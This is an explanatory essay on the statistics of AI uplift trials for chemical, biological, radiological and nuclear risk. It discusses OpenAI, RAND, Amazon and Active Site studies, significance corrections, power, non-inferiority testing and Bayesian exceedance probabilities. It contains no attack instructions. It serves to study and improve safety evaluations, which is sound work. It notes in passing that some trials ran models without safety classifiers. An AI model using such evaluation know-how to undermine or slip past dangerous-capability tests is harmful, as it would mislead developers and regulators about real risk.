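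Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He thinks the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy answers that question without a correction, and by OpenAI's own account the result would have been significant. Marcus thinks OpenAI did the opposite of p-hacking, probably by accident, and made a real effect look like no effect.

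The case for correcting for multiple comparisons is that OpenAI ran many tests. Its write-up lists five metrics and doesn't single out total accuracy as the main one. Total completeness or the number of people scoring 8 would also have been a reasonable choice. If researchers can choose the main metric after seeing the data, they will often find one that looks significant. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), a paper on evaluation standards, warns that hunting for effects after data collection greatly increases false discoveries. Many journals, though not machine learning conferences, therefore require researchers to preregister field experiments by filing their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance.

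Marcus has the stronger argument on the question that matters for safety, which is whether GPT-4 made people more accurate overall. That is one question, or two if experts and students count separately, and correcting for two tests only lowers the significance threshold to 0.025. Whether GPT-4 helped students with one particular task is one of 50 questions, so anyone who picks it out should correct for the other 49. But Marcus's argument depends on OpenAI having chosen total accuracy beforehand, and only a preregistered plan could show that. He seems to accept this, since he calls for a repeat with more experts and a single preregistered test.

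A person's average over five tasks is also less noisy than their score on any one of them, so OpenAI lost precision by splitting the data into tasks, even before it made any corrections. Suppose that scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2 points and that any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people per arm, a gain of 0.88 points on a single task has a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. The same gain averaged over all five tasks has a p-value of about 0.01.

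Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point mark with GPT-4 than without it, and he compares this to five coins all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent like coin tosses. If the experts with GPT-4 happened to be slightly more skilled, that would tilt all five comparisons in their favour. If the five differences had a correlation of 0.5, they would all favour GPT-4 by chance one time in six.

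He also points out that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark on the formulation task, against 1 of 25 without it, and calls this a fourfold increase. Fisher's exact test gives these counts a two-sided p-value of 0.35. Because he picked this task after seeing the results, the comparison also needs correcting for multiple comparisons.

His objection to the 8-point mark is sound. Any cut-off discards information, because someone who improves from 3 to 7 counts as no change. We also don't know how scoring 8 points in a five-hour session relates to success in the real world, where a group could take far longer and learn from its mistakes.

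### What 25 people per arm can detect

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Before a trial, researchers can turn this around and work out the smallest effect they have a good chance of detecting. For two arms of *n* people each, measured in standard deviations of the scores, it is approximately

smallest detectable effect = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(2/*n*)

Here √(2/*n*) is the standard error of the difference between the arms, *z*₁ is the number of standard errors a result must exceed to be significant, and *z*₂ is the extra margin, also in standard errors, for the desired power. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.84. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is 0.283, so the smallest detectable effect is (1.645 + 0.84) × 0.283, or about 0.7 standard deviations.

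Correcting for 50 tests lowers the significance level to 0.1% and raises *z*₁ to 3.09, which increases the smallest detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person with the model does better than about 87% of people without it.

In points, again assuming a standard deviation of 2, the chances of detecting a gain on a single task are:

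| True gain from the model | Chance of detection without correction | Chance of detection corrected for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.88 points | 46% | 6% |
| 1.5 points | 84% | 33% |
| 2 points | 97% | 67% |

If GPT-4 really added 0.88 points on a task, OpenAI's corrected test would have missed it about 15 times out of 16. The company acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It limited the number of participants partly because each one learns something about making biological threats.

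Because under-powered trials are common, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard of 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also want researchers to publish p-values with and without correction. Their example of a smallest worrying effect is a fivefold improvement, but the sample a trial needs depends heavily on which effect is chosen. If 10% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs only about 26 people per arm for a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The same trial would detect a doubling, to 20%, only about a quarter of the time, so a developer whose harm threshold is a twofold improvement would learn very little from it.

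Success rates are harder to compare than scores when success is rare, so sample size still limits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 people.

### How far a null result should change anyone's mind

Analysts calculate a p-value by assuming that there is no effect, so RAND's p-value of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that the models made no difference, and a p-value of 0.03 wouldn't mean a 97% chance of real uplift. To calculate the probability of an effect, analysts also need a prior and the power of the trial.

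A simplified case makes this easier to see. Suppose a model either adds nothing or adds 0.88 points on a task, with 25 people per arm and the same standard deviation as before. The probability that it helps, once someone knows only whether the test was significant, is then:

| Probability of uplift before the trial | After a significant result | After a null result | After a null result with correction for 50 tests |
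|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% | 48% |
| 90% | 99% | 84% | 89% |

Someone who thought uplift unlikely before the trial should consider it about as likely as not after a significant result. The last column is more worrying for safety. Someone who gave uplift a 50% probability beforehand should lower it only to 48% after a null result under the Bonferroni correction, because the trial was very likely to miss the effect even if it existed.

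"Not significant" is also a poor summary of the data, because a non-significant result can still be evidence for uplift. For example, an observed gain of exactly 0.88 points is not significant on a single task, even without correction, but it is about 3.4 times as probable if the model adds 0.88 points as if it adds nothing. Anyone who takes the size of the gain into account should therefore raise their probability of uplift from 50% to about 77%.

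In another example, the expert counts on the formulation task were 4 successes out of 25 with GPT-4 and 1 out of 25 without it, which gives a p-value of 0.35. With the flat prior used earlier for invented trials, the same counts give a probability of about 65% that GPT-4 more than doubled the chance of reaching 8 points. This estimate favors Marcus's argument because it ignores the fact that he picked the task, and it depends heavily on the prior because there were so few successes. Even so, most readers would take "no significant difference" to mean a much lower probability.

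### Significant results that don't establish danger

Recent computer-based trials often find significant uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biosecurity-relevant questions for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Chance does not plausibly explain this difference, and even the low end of the interval is more than a doubling of accuracy.

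But the ratio compares correct answers to test questions. It can be read as a ratio of successful attacks only if attackers are held back by being unable to answer such questions, and a significance test doesn't check whether they are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns that strong performance on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work. Participants in both arms of that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual language model.

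Even with a good proxy, a large trial, like the invented one with 2,000 people per arm, can find a significant effect far below the harm threshold. Some researchers therefore also require the effect to reach a minimum size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some participants had a pre-release model from the start, some had only the internet, and some made a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model.

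Experts graded the plans on several metrics. Under the trial's rule, the model gives "material uplift" if its benefit on any metric is both statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the metric's range. The benefit must meet both conditions when people plan from scratch and when they revise. Only the radiological domain met this rule. In the chemical domain, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans but not the technical side, and this did not count as material uplift.

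The size requirement prevents alarms over trivial effects, but it makes real ones easier to miss. It applies to the observed gain, which falls below the true gain by chance about half the time. If a model's true benefit on some metric is exactly 10% of the range in both comparisons, each comparison has at best an even chance of passing. If the comparisons were independent, both would pass no more than a quarter of the time. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the comparisons share some control plans and the model could pass on any of several metrics. Even so, a domain that fails the rule may well have a true uplift above 10%.

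Amazon then trained the model further against the radiological problem and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the limits when retested. The more likely the retest was to detect a model that still exceeded them, the more reassuring this result is.

### Choosing which mistake to make

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a false negative. This makes sense in a field where the main worry is publishing effects that aren't real. In a safety trial, a false positive means restricting a harmless model, while a false negative means releasing a dangerous one. OpenAI noted in discussing its own study that many modern methods aim to minimise false positives, but that false negatives may be much worse in evaluations of model risk.

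The obvious remedy is to relax the significance level. In the earlier example, with 25 people per arm and a true gain of 0.88 points, the available trade-offs are:

| Chance of flagging a model that adds nothing | Chance of missing a model that adds 0.88 points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (corrected for 50 tests) | 94% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 54% | 5% |

Applying the Bonferroni correction means accepting the error rates in the top row, which is hard to defend if missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. At the level in the bottom row, a developer would miss only one dangerous model in 20 but flag more than half of the harmless ones, including some whose users did slightly worse than the control arm. Relaxing the level means missing fewer dangerous models but flagging more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires more people or less noisy scores. With about 110 people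 per arm, both error rates would be 5%.

The best row depends on how bad each mistake would be and how many models are dangerous to begin with. The release decision requires both, but the trial doesn't measure either.

### Finding out why people fail

Walsh also notes that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been significant. RAND's difference was negative, so a significant result would have meant that the models made the plans significantly worse. He is more interested in what the scores leave out. None of RAND's plans was likely to succeed, but they may have failed for different reasons, and comparing those reasons might suggest ways to reduce the risk. OpenAI's scoring also hid such differences, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who knew almost everything could therefore score about the same as someone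 who knew nothing.

In RAND's study, the scores of the LLM A and LLM B groups were both statistically indistinguishable from those of the internet-only cells, but the chat logs and interviews show different problems with the two models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B was more forthcoming, but users had to check its answers, and some thought it slowed them down. The risks also differ, because someone who gets around LLM A's refusals might find it useful, while LLM B's users would need a more accurate model.

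Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) take this argument furthest in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine, harmless three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

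Fisher's exact test gives that result a p-value of 0.52. With five people per arm, only a gap of four or more people would have been significant. The size of the effect also depends on what counts as success:

| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

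Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the rates don't show what the participants could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues don't regard the lack of significance as a failure. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis testing to make sense in this field. They think researchers should describe how a model changes what people do, measuring each stage separately, and put the mechanisms of uplift ahead of significance. While preparing the pilot, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the trial, some participants found o1's answers so detailed that they slowed the work down. Observations like these could suggest safeguards that a p-value would not, such as refusing to give instructions for particular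 equipment.

Under one proposed rule of thumb, the treatment arm should have about 100 people if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the trial can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. A 95% chance takes about 300 people, so dropping significance tests doesn't make small trials adequate.

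Their argument is strongest for early studies, when researchers don't yet know where a model helps. A mechanism also carries over to new situations better than an average does. If people fail because the model invents buttons, a later model that doesn't will probably help them more. The argument is weaker as a case against measuring the size of the effect. They write that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" situation that needs a single answer. But a developer with a finished model does have to decide whether to release it, and can't judge whether the model helps too much just from knowing how it helps. Anthropic used the results of a trial with 8 to 10 people per group in deciding on safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

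## How can a trial be tested against the threshold instead of against zero?

An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference. Analysts can build the harm threshold into the null hypothesis instead. In a minimum-effect test, they presume that uplift is no higher than the threshold until the data show otherwise. In a non-inferiority test, they start from the opposite presumption, that uplift is at least as high as the threshold, and reject it only if the data show that uplift is lower.

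The term "non-inferiority" comes from medicine. A company with a new drug often can't ethically give half its patients a placebo, so it compares the drug with an existing treatment and tries to show that it isn't unacceptably worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the standard method. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a margin, *M*, which the company fixes in advance. The company calculates a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is, and rejects the null hypothesis if the upper end is below *M*. A drug that is worse by *M* then passes only about 2.5% of the time. An uplift trial can use the same method, with uplift in place of the difference between the drugs and the harm threshold in place of *M*.

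That guidance covers only effectiveness. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a closer parallel, "non-inferior safety". The company compares its drug with another treatment, a placebo or no treatment, and tries to show that the drug doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. The draft also covers equivalence tests, in which the whole interval must lie between a lower and an upper limit. A safety trial of an AI model needs only the upper limit, because a model that makes attackers less competent is not a danger.

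### Three results on a 100-point scale

Suppose that experts score plans out of 100, the harm threshold is a gain of 10 points, and the standard error of the estimated gain is 4. Here are three invented results:

| Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval | p-value against zero | p-value against "at most 10" | p-value against "at least 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 to 19.8 | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
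| 9 | 1.2 to 16.8 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −5.8 to 9.8 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An estimate of 12 is highly significant against zero, but it doesn't establish that the true gain exceeds the threshold of 10. If the true gain were exactly 10, nearly a third of such trials would give an estimate of 12 or more. An estimate of 9 is below the threshold but compatible with a true gain of 16.

Only the estimate of 2 is conclusive about the threshold. It rejects an uplift of at least 10 at about the 2.5% level, so it would just pass a non-inferiority test. It passes because its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude 10. Non-significance against zero does not suffice, because an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 8 would also be non-significant, but its interval would extend to nearly 18.

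A trial can also find real uplift and show that it is tolerable. In the earlier invented trial with 2,000 people per arm, the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 1.07 to 1.35, which is above 1 but well short of a doubling. FDA's guidance includes an equivalent case, in which a new drug passes the non-inferiority test but is also significantly worse than the old one.

### Who has to prove what

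With a standard error of 4, an estimate must be above 17.8 to show that the gain exceeds 10, and below 2.2 to show that it doesn't. Anything in between leaves both null hypotheses standing, and the presumption decides what happens to the model. Suppose that a developer restricts a model whenever the trial shows that it is above the threshold (minimum-effect test), or whenever the trial fails to show that it is below (non-inferiority test):

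| True gain | Chance of restriction, minimum-effect test | Chance of restriction, non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 29% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 76% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 15 | 24% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 71% | over 99.9% |

Under the minimum-effect test, the developer fails to restrict a model with one and a half times the tolerable gain three times out of four. Under the non-inferiority test, the developer restricts a model that provides no gain 29% of the time, and one with half the tolerable gain 76% of the time.

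The best argument for presuming that a model is dangerous is that it gives the developer, who usually pays for the trial and chooses its size, a reason to recruit more people. A small trial can hardly ever show that uplift is below the threshold. If the model were presumed safe instead, a small trial would favour release, because almost no result from ten people per arm could show that uplift exceeds the threshold.

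Testing against the threshold may require a trial that is too big to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 4 of the 77 participants with language models succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.22 to 2.8. The p-value against "at least a doubling" is about 0.08, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling at the usual 0.05 level. If 6% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 500 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

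The European Medicines Agency tells drug companies not to choose a margin just because a trial can exclude it. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a difference that matters, the agency wants the company to admit that. An AI developer in that position might be tempted to raise the harm threshold to something its trial can exclude, which is what the agency advises against.

Presuming that the model is dangerous also doesn't protect against a careless trial. The agency warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely in a non-inferiority test. An uplift trial could have this problem if some people in the control arm secretly use AI, or if people in the treatment arm barely use the model. Adding participants won't help, because it only narrows the interval around an estimate that is too low.

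Drug companies can check a trial's sensitivity by adding a placebo arm and seeing whether the established drug beats it. An uplift trial could similarly add an arm in which participants get help that ought to work, such as a human expert on call. If the expert made no difference, a null result for the model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

### When regulators presumed harm

The FDA has presumed harm on a large scale, for new diabetes drugs. In 2007, researchers who pooled trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%. *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) describes the rule that the agency introduced in 2008. Before approval, the maker of a new diabetes drug had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for its cardiovascular risk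 ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was above 1.3, the company would very likely have to run a large trial after launch to show that it was below 1.3.

If a drug has no effect on the heart, excluding 1.3 takes about five times as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths among the patients as excluding 1.8. Companies ran many large trials, and by March 2020 none had found a raised risk of the heart attacks and strokes that prompted the rule. Some found that the drug protected the heart, which they were not required to show. FDA withdrew the rule in a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). By then it had also lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone. Turner, a critic from the start, had testified that the pooled analysis deserved no weight.

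The drugs' safety is well established only because the companies had to run the trials, so the presumption was not a waste of money. The two-stage design seems worth copying. A developer could meet a loose limit before giving vetted customers access and a tighter one before opening the model to everyone. The design would not suit a model with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights if the later trial goes badly.

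### Amazon's trial in four domains

Amazon's safety framework sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" over other public research and tools. Gupta and colleagues try to turn this threshold into Threshold Exceedance Criteria that researchers can test in a trial. They report 527 participants, although their group sizes add up to 531. In three of the four domains, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain had no minimum.

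Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. The control and treatment groups wrote their plans in a single six-hour session. The crossover group first wrote its plans in a six-hour session using internet search, then came back for four hours to revise them with the model.

This design gives two estimates of uplift. For creating a plan, Gupta and colleagues compare the treatment group's plans with all the plans from the first day's internet-only sessions. They use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group has more of the high ranks than chance would explain. For revising a plan, they compare each crossover participant's second version with the first, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. Neither test requires the scores to follow a bell curve.

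At least two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism and law enforcement rated each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The 67 experts scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the percentage chance that each stage, and the plan as a whole, would succeed. An extra expert stepped in when two ratings were far apart.

Besides material uplift (a significant gain of at least 10% of a metric's range, in both comparisons), the overall verdict requires the model to meet three other criteria:

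- Experts rate its instruction as equal to a specialist's or better in at least 10% of the sample.
- More than 70% of the plans written with it involve at least one exchange of technical instruction, which the researchers detect by keywords.
- The rated chance of success exceeds the success rate of real plots in the past.

The model met the two criteria about instruction in every domain, so they did nothing to separate one domain from another. Gupta and colleagues themselves call expert-level instruction a baseline capability. The comparison with past plots did separate the domains:

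| Domain | Past plots that used the weapon | Experts' rating of plans with the model | Past plots with mass casualties | Experts' rating of plans with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% (smuggling) | 8% | – | – |

Only the radiological domain, the one with material uplift, exceeded both marks. In discussing that uplift, Gupta and colleagues mention a significant gain only for creating plans, so it is unclear whether revision passed too.

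These marks measure how often past attackers succeeded, not how much the model helps, so plans written with internet search alone might also exceed them. The marks are also easier to pass where past attackers did worse. The chemical plans' 11% chance of delivery failed against their mark of 55% but would have passed against the radiological mark of 7%. That 7% comes from 3 of 42 plots, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 20%.

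### What the 10% rule tests

The rule for material uplift applies the 10% threshold only to the best estimate and tests significance against zero. The invented estimate of 12, with a standard error of 4, meets the size requirement and stays significant after a correction for ten tests. But an estimate of 12 would not be surprising if the true gain were 10, or even 8.

A standard error of 4 is realistic for this trial. If scores on a 100-point metric have a standard deviation of 20, comparing the 35 radiological plans created with the model with the 85 written without it gives a standard error of almost exactly 4. Suppose the revision comparison is equally precise, the two are independent, and the correction covers 20 tests. On a single metric, the chances of passing are:

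| True gain | One comparison passes | Both comparisons pass | Minimum-effect test against 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 30% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 77% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% | 71% |

Gupta and colleagues want both comparisons to pass so that any uplift they report is a substantive improvement and not noise. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but a model with a true gain of 15 in both comparisons is missed 41% of the time, up from 23% with one comparison. Each further criterion raises the miss rate. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria, it would meet all four only 41% of the time.

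The requirement is also hard to defend as a definition of danger. Gupta and colleagues found that creating and revising changed significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain, and they rightly conclude that the two measure different things. A model that greatly helps people who start from nothing is therefore dangerous even if it does nothing for people who already have a plan, but the rule would not classify it as dangerous.

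On the other hand, only one of a domain's metrics needs to pass, which makes false alarms more likely. The Bonferroni correction limits false claims that a gain is above zero, but it isn't designed to limit false claims that a gain is above 10, which become more likely as the number of noisy estimates grows. If a domain had 20 independent metrics, each with a true gain of 7, at least one would pass both comparisons about 19% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the actual rate would be lower.

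The two parts of the rule can also give different results, because one depends on ranks and the other on averages. Suppose a comparison is the size of the chemical one, with 45 plans created with the model and 92 without. The model raises 9 people's scores by 60 points, above everyone in the control arm, and does nothing for the other 36. The average gain is 12 points, which is large enough, but the rank test gives a p-value of about 0.06 even before correction. The model therefore fails to qualify as giving material uplift, even though it made a fifth of its users far more capable.

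Amazon could test against the threshold by subtracting 10 points from the score of every plan created with the model and repeating its rank test. This would test whether the gain exceeds 10 points, assuming the model shifts everyone's score about equally. The same test in the other direction would check whether the gain is below 10.

Testing in that other direction matters for the domains that Amazon cleared. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) describes a trial with nearly 800 participants, also run with Nemesys Insights, that found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. (Gupta and colleagues don't name their model, so this may be the same trial.) Krishna and colleagues write that the results for the other three domains confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems". Passing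 a rule that presumes safety doesn't confirm this, because a model also passes when the trial is too noisy to detect the uplift. To support the claim, Amazon would need to show that the upper ends of the intervals for those domains are below 10%.

### Ratings, revisions and the retest

The revision estimate has a flaw of its own, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours and a second look at their work, which would probably have improved many plans even without the model. If four more hours of internet search would have added 6 points, an observed gain of 10 means the model added only 4. Inviting the control group back for a second day with internet search would fix this.

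No one carried out any of the plans, so every score is an expert's opinion of a document. Gupta and colleagues say that this is unavoidable in such research, and that meeting a criterion doesn't mean that a plan would work. The experts' opinions also varied widely with their background. For biological plans written with the model, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, compared with 19.6% for the operational specialists. The criterion uses the lower figure, which is under the 4% mark, though the higher figure is nearly five times that mark.

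Gupta and colleagues accept that the scoring, scenarios and cut-offs will need recalibration as models improve. They chose the 10% and 70% cut-offs for instruction after discussion with experts. They present the results as part of a process for finding and reducing risk before release, not as a description of the product that people can use. The trial succeeded by that standard, because it led Amazon to act on the radiological problem before release.

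They give no figures for the retest that the changed model passed. Once a trial has found uplift, it makes sense to presume that the uplift is still there until a retest shows otherwise. Amazon's rule instead treats the uplift as gone unless the retest finds it, so a smaller retest is easier to pass. Under the same assumptions as before, a model whose true gain on one metric was still 15 would pass a retest of the original size 41% of the time, and one with a quarter as many people 98% of the time.

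## How is the probability of exceeding the threshold computed?

An analyst can calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold with simple arithmetic on a trial's counts, or with a statistical model of what each participant managed to do. Both methods can be used on the laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 novices succeeded with language models, compared with 5 of 76 without them. They give nearly the same probability that the language models doubled the success rate, but different probabilities that the language models helped at all.

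### Nine successes among 153 people

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a short account of the trial by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran it and published the results in February 2026. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly science undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the mid-2025 models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with minimal instructions.

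The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring liquids, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final measurement task. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, because failing any one breaks the sequence. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not.

The success rate for the core sequence was 5.2% with the models (the treatment arm) and 6.6% without them (the control arm). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.759, which is the chance that the treatment arm would do at least this well if the models made no difference. The p-value is above one half because the treatment arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

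The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is slightly more than a doubling and would have meant about 16 extra successes in an arm of 75. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster was also optimistic, expecting 12% without the models and 27% with them. At the base rate the researchers actually found, a doubling means only about five extra successes. They calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here is a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%.

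There were many more successes at the separate tasks:

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Final measurement | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
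| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Growing cells showed the clearest sign of uplift: 69% of participants succeeded with the models and 55% without (p = 0.059). Participants with the models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who followed the protocol closely, the ratio was 1.28 (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because people who keep attending may differ between the arms in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

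The growing-cells task could never have shown a doubling, because a base rate of 55% caps the ratio at 1.8.

### Two lines of arithmetic

For the core sequence, the logarithm of the risk ratio and its standard error are

ln[(4/77) ÷ (5/76)] = −0.236

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651

The next ingredient is a prior for the log ratio. A nearly flat one is a bell curve centred on zero, or no effect, with a very large standard deviation, say *τ* = 10. When the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, so is the posterior. Its mean and variance are

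posterior mean = *w* × estimate

posterior variance = *w* × (standard error)²

where *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + (standard error)²)

The weight *w* is the share of the estimate that comes from the data. Here it is 100 ÷ 100.42, or 0.996, so we can ignore the prior. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on −0.236 with a standard deviation of 0.651.

The probability of exceeding a threshold *T* is the area under this curve above ln *T*. For a doubling, *T* is 2 and ln *T* is 0.693, which is (0.693 + 0.236) ÷ 0.651, or 1.43, standard deviations above the centre. About 7.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives a 36% chance that the ratio is above 1 and a 0.2% chance that it is above 5.

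The p-value against "at least a doubling" was also about 0.08, because the two calculations are identical when the prior on the log ratio is flat and the likelihood is a bell curve. But the p-value is the chance of a result this low or lower if the true ratio were exactly 2, whereas the exceedance probability is the chance that the true ratio is above 2. The exceedance probability holds only for someone who accepts the flat prior.

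This prior treats a ratio between 1 and 2 as no more likely than one between 100 and 200, which nobody would believe about uplift.

### Drawing from two beta distributions

The bell curve is an approximation, and it is least accurate when successes are rare. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, the formula for the standard error would have required dividing by zero. Analysts can avoid the approximation by modelling the two success rates separately and then computing their ratio.

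The usual tool is the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior already used for the invented trials. After *s* successes and *f* failures, it becomes a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) posterior. This is Bayes' theorem worked out exactly for success-or-failure data, so updating takes nothing more than addition:

- With models: 4 successes and 73 failures give Beta(5, 74), with a mean of 6.3%.
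- Internet only: 5 successes and 71 failures give Beta(6, 72), with a mean of 7.7%.

The ratio of two beta-distributed rates has no convenient formula, so analysts simulate it. A computer repeatedly draws one rate from each distribution and divides the first by the second. For example, rates of 5.8% and 7.9% give a ratio of 0.73, which is below a threshold of 2, while rates of 8.1% and 3.6% give a ratio of 2.25, which exceeds it. The exceedance probability is the share of pairs whose ratio exceeds the threshold. With 100,000 pairs, the simulation error is under a tenth of a percentage point.

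| Threshold for the risk ratio | Bell-curve approximation | Beta distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The methods agree closely even with only nine successes. The small differences arise partly because a flat prior on each success rate isn't the same as a flat prior on the log ratio. If none of the 76 people in the control arm had succeeded, the beta method would still have given an 87% chance that the ratio was above 2, but that figure would have depended heavily on how the prior treats rates close to zero.

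*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) recommends the same approach for scoring language models on benchmarks. It notes that bell-curve methods often understate the uncertainty in small samples and can produce impossible intervals. For example, one success in 77 gives a bell-curve interval that starts below 0%. The paper also advises against declaring one model better than another while their credible intervals overlap. That rule would suit an uplift trial poorly, because the intervals of two small arms can overlap even when uplift is quite likely to exceed the threshold.

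The same draws also give the probability of exceeding a threshold stated in percentage points. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. Based on the draws, the chance that the mid-2025 models had an effect that large is well under 0.1%. The chance of a doubling is higher, at 7%, because doubling such a low base rate adds only a few points.

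### Using the other tasks

All of these figures depend on the nine people who finished the core sequence, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. If two more people with the models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the chance of a doubling would have been 18% instead of 8%.

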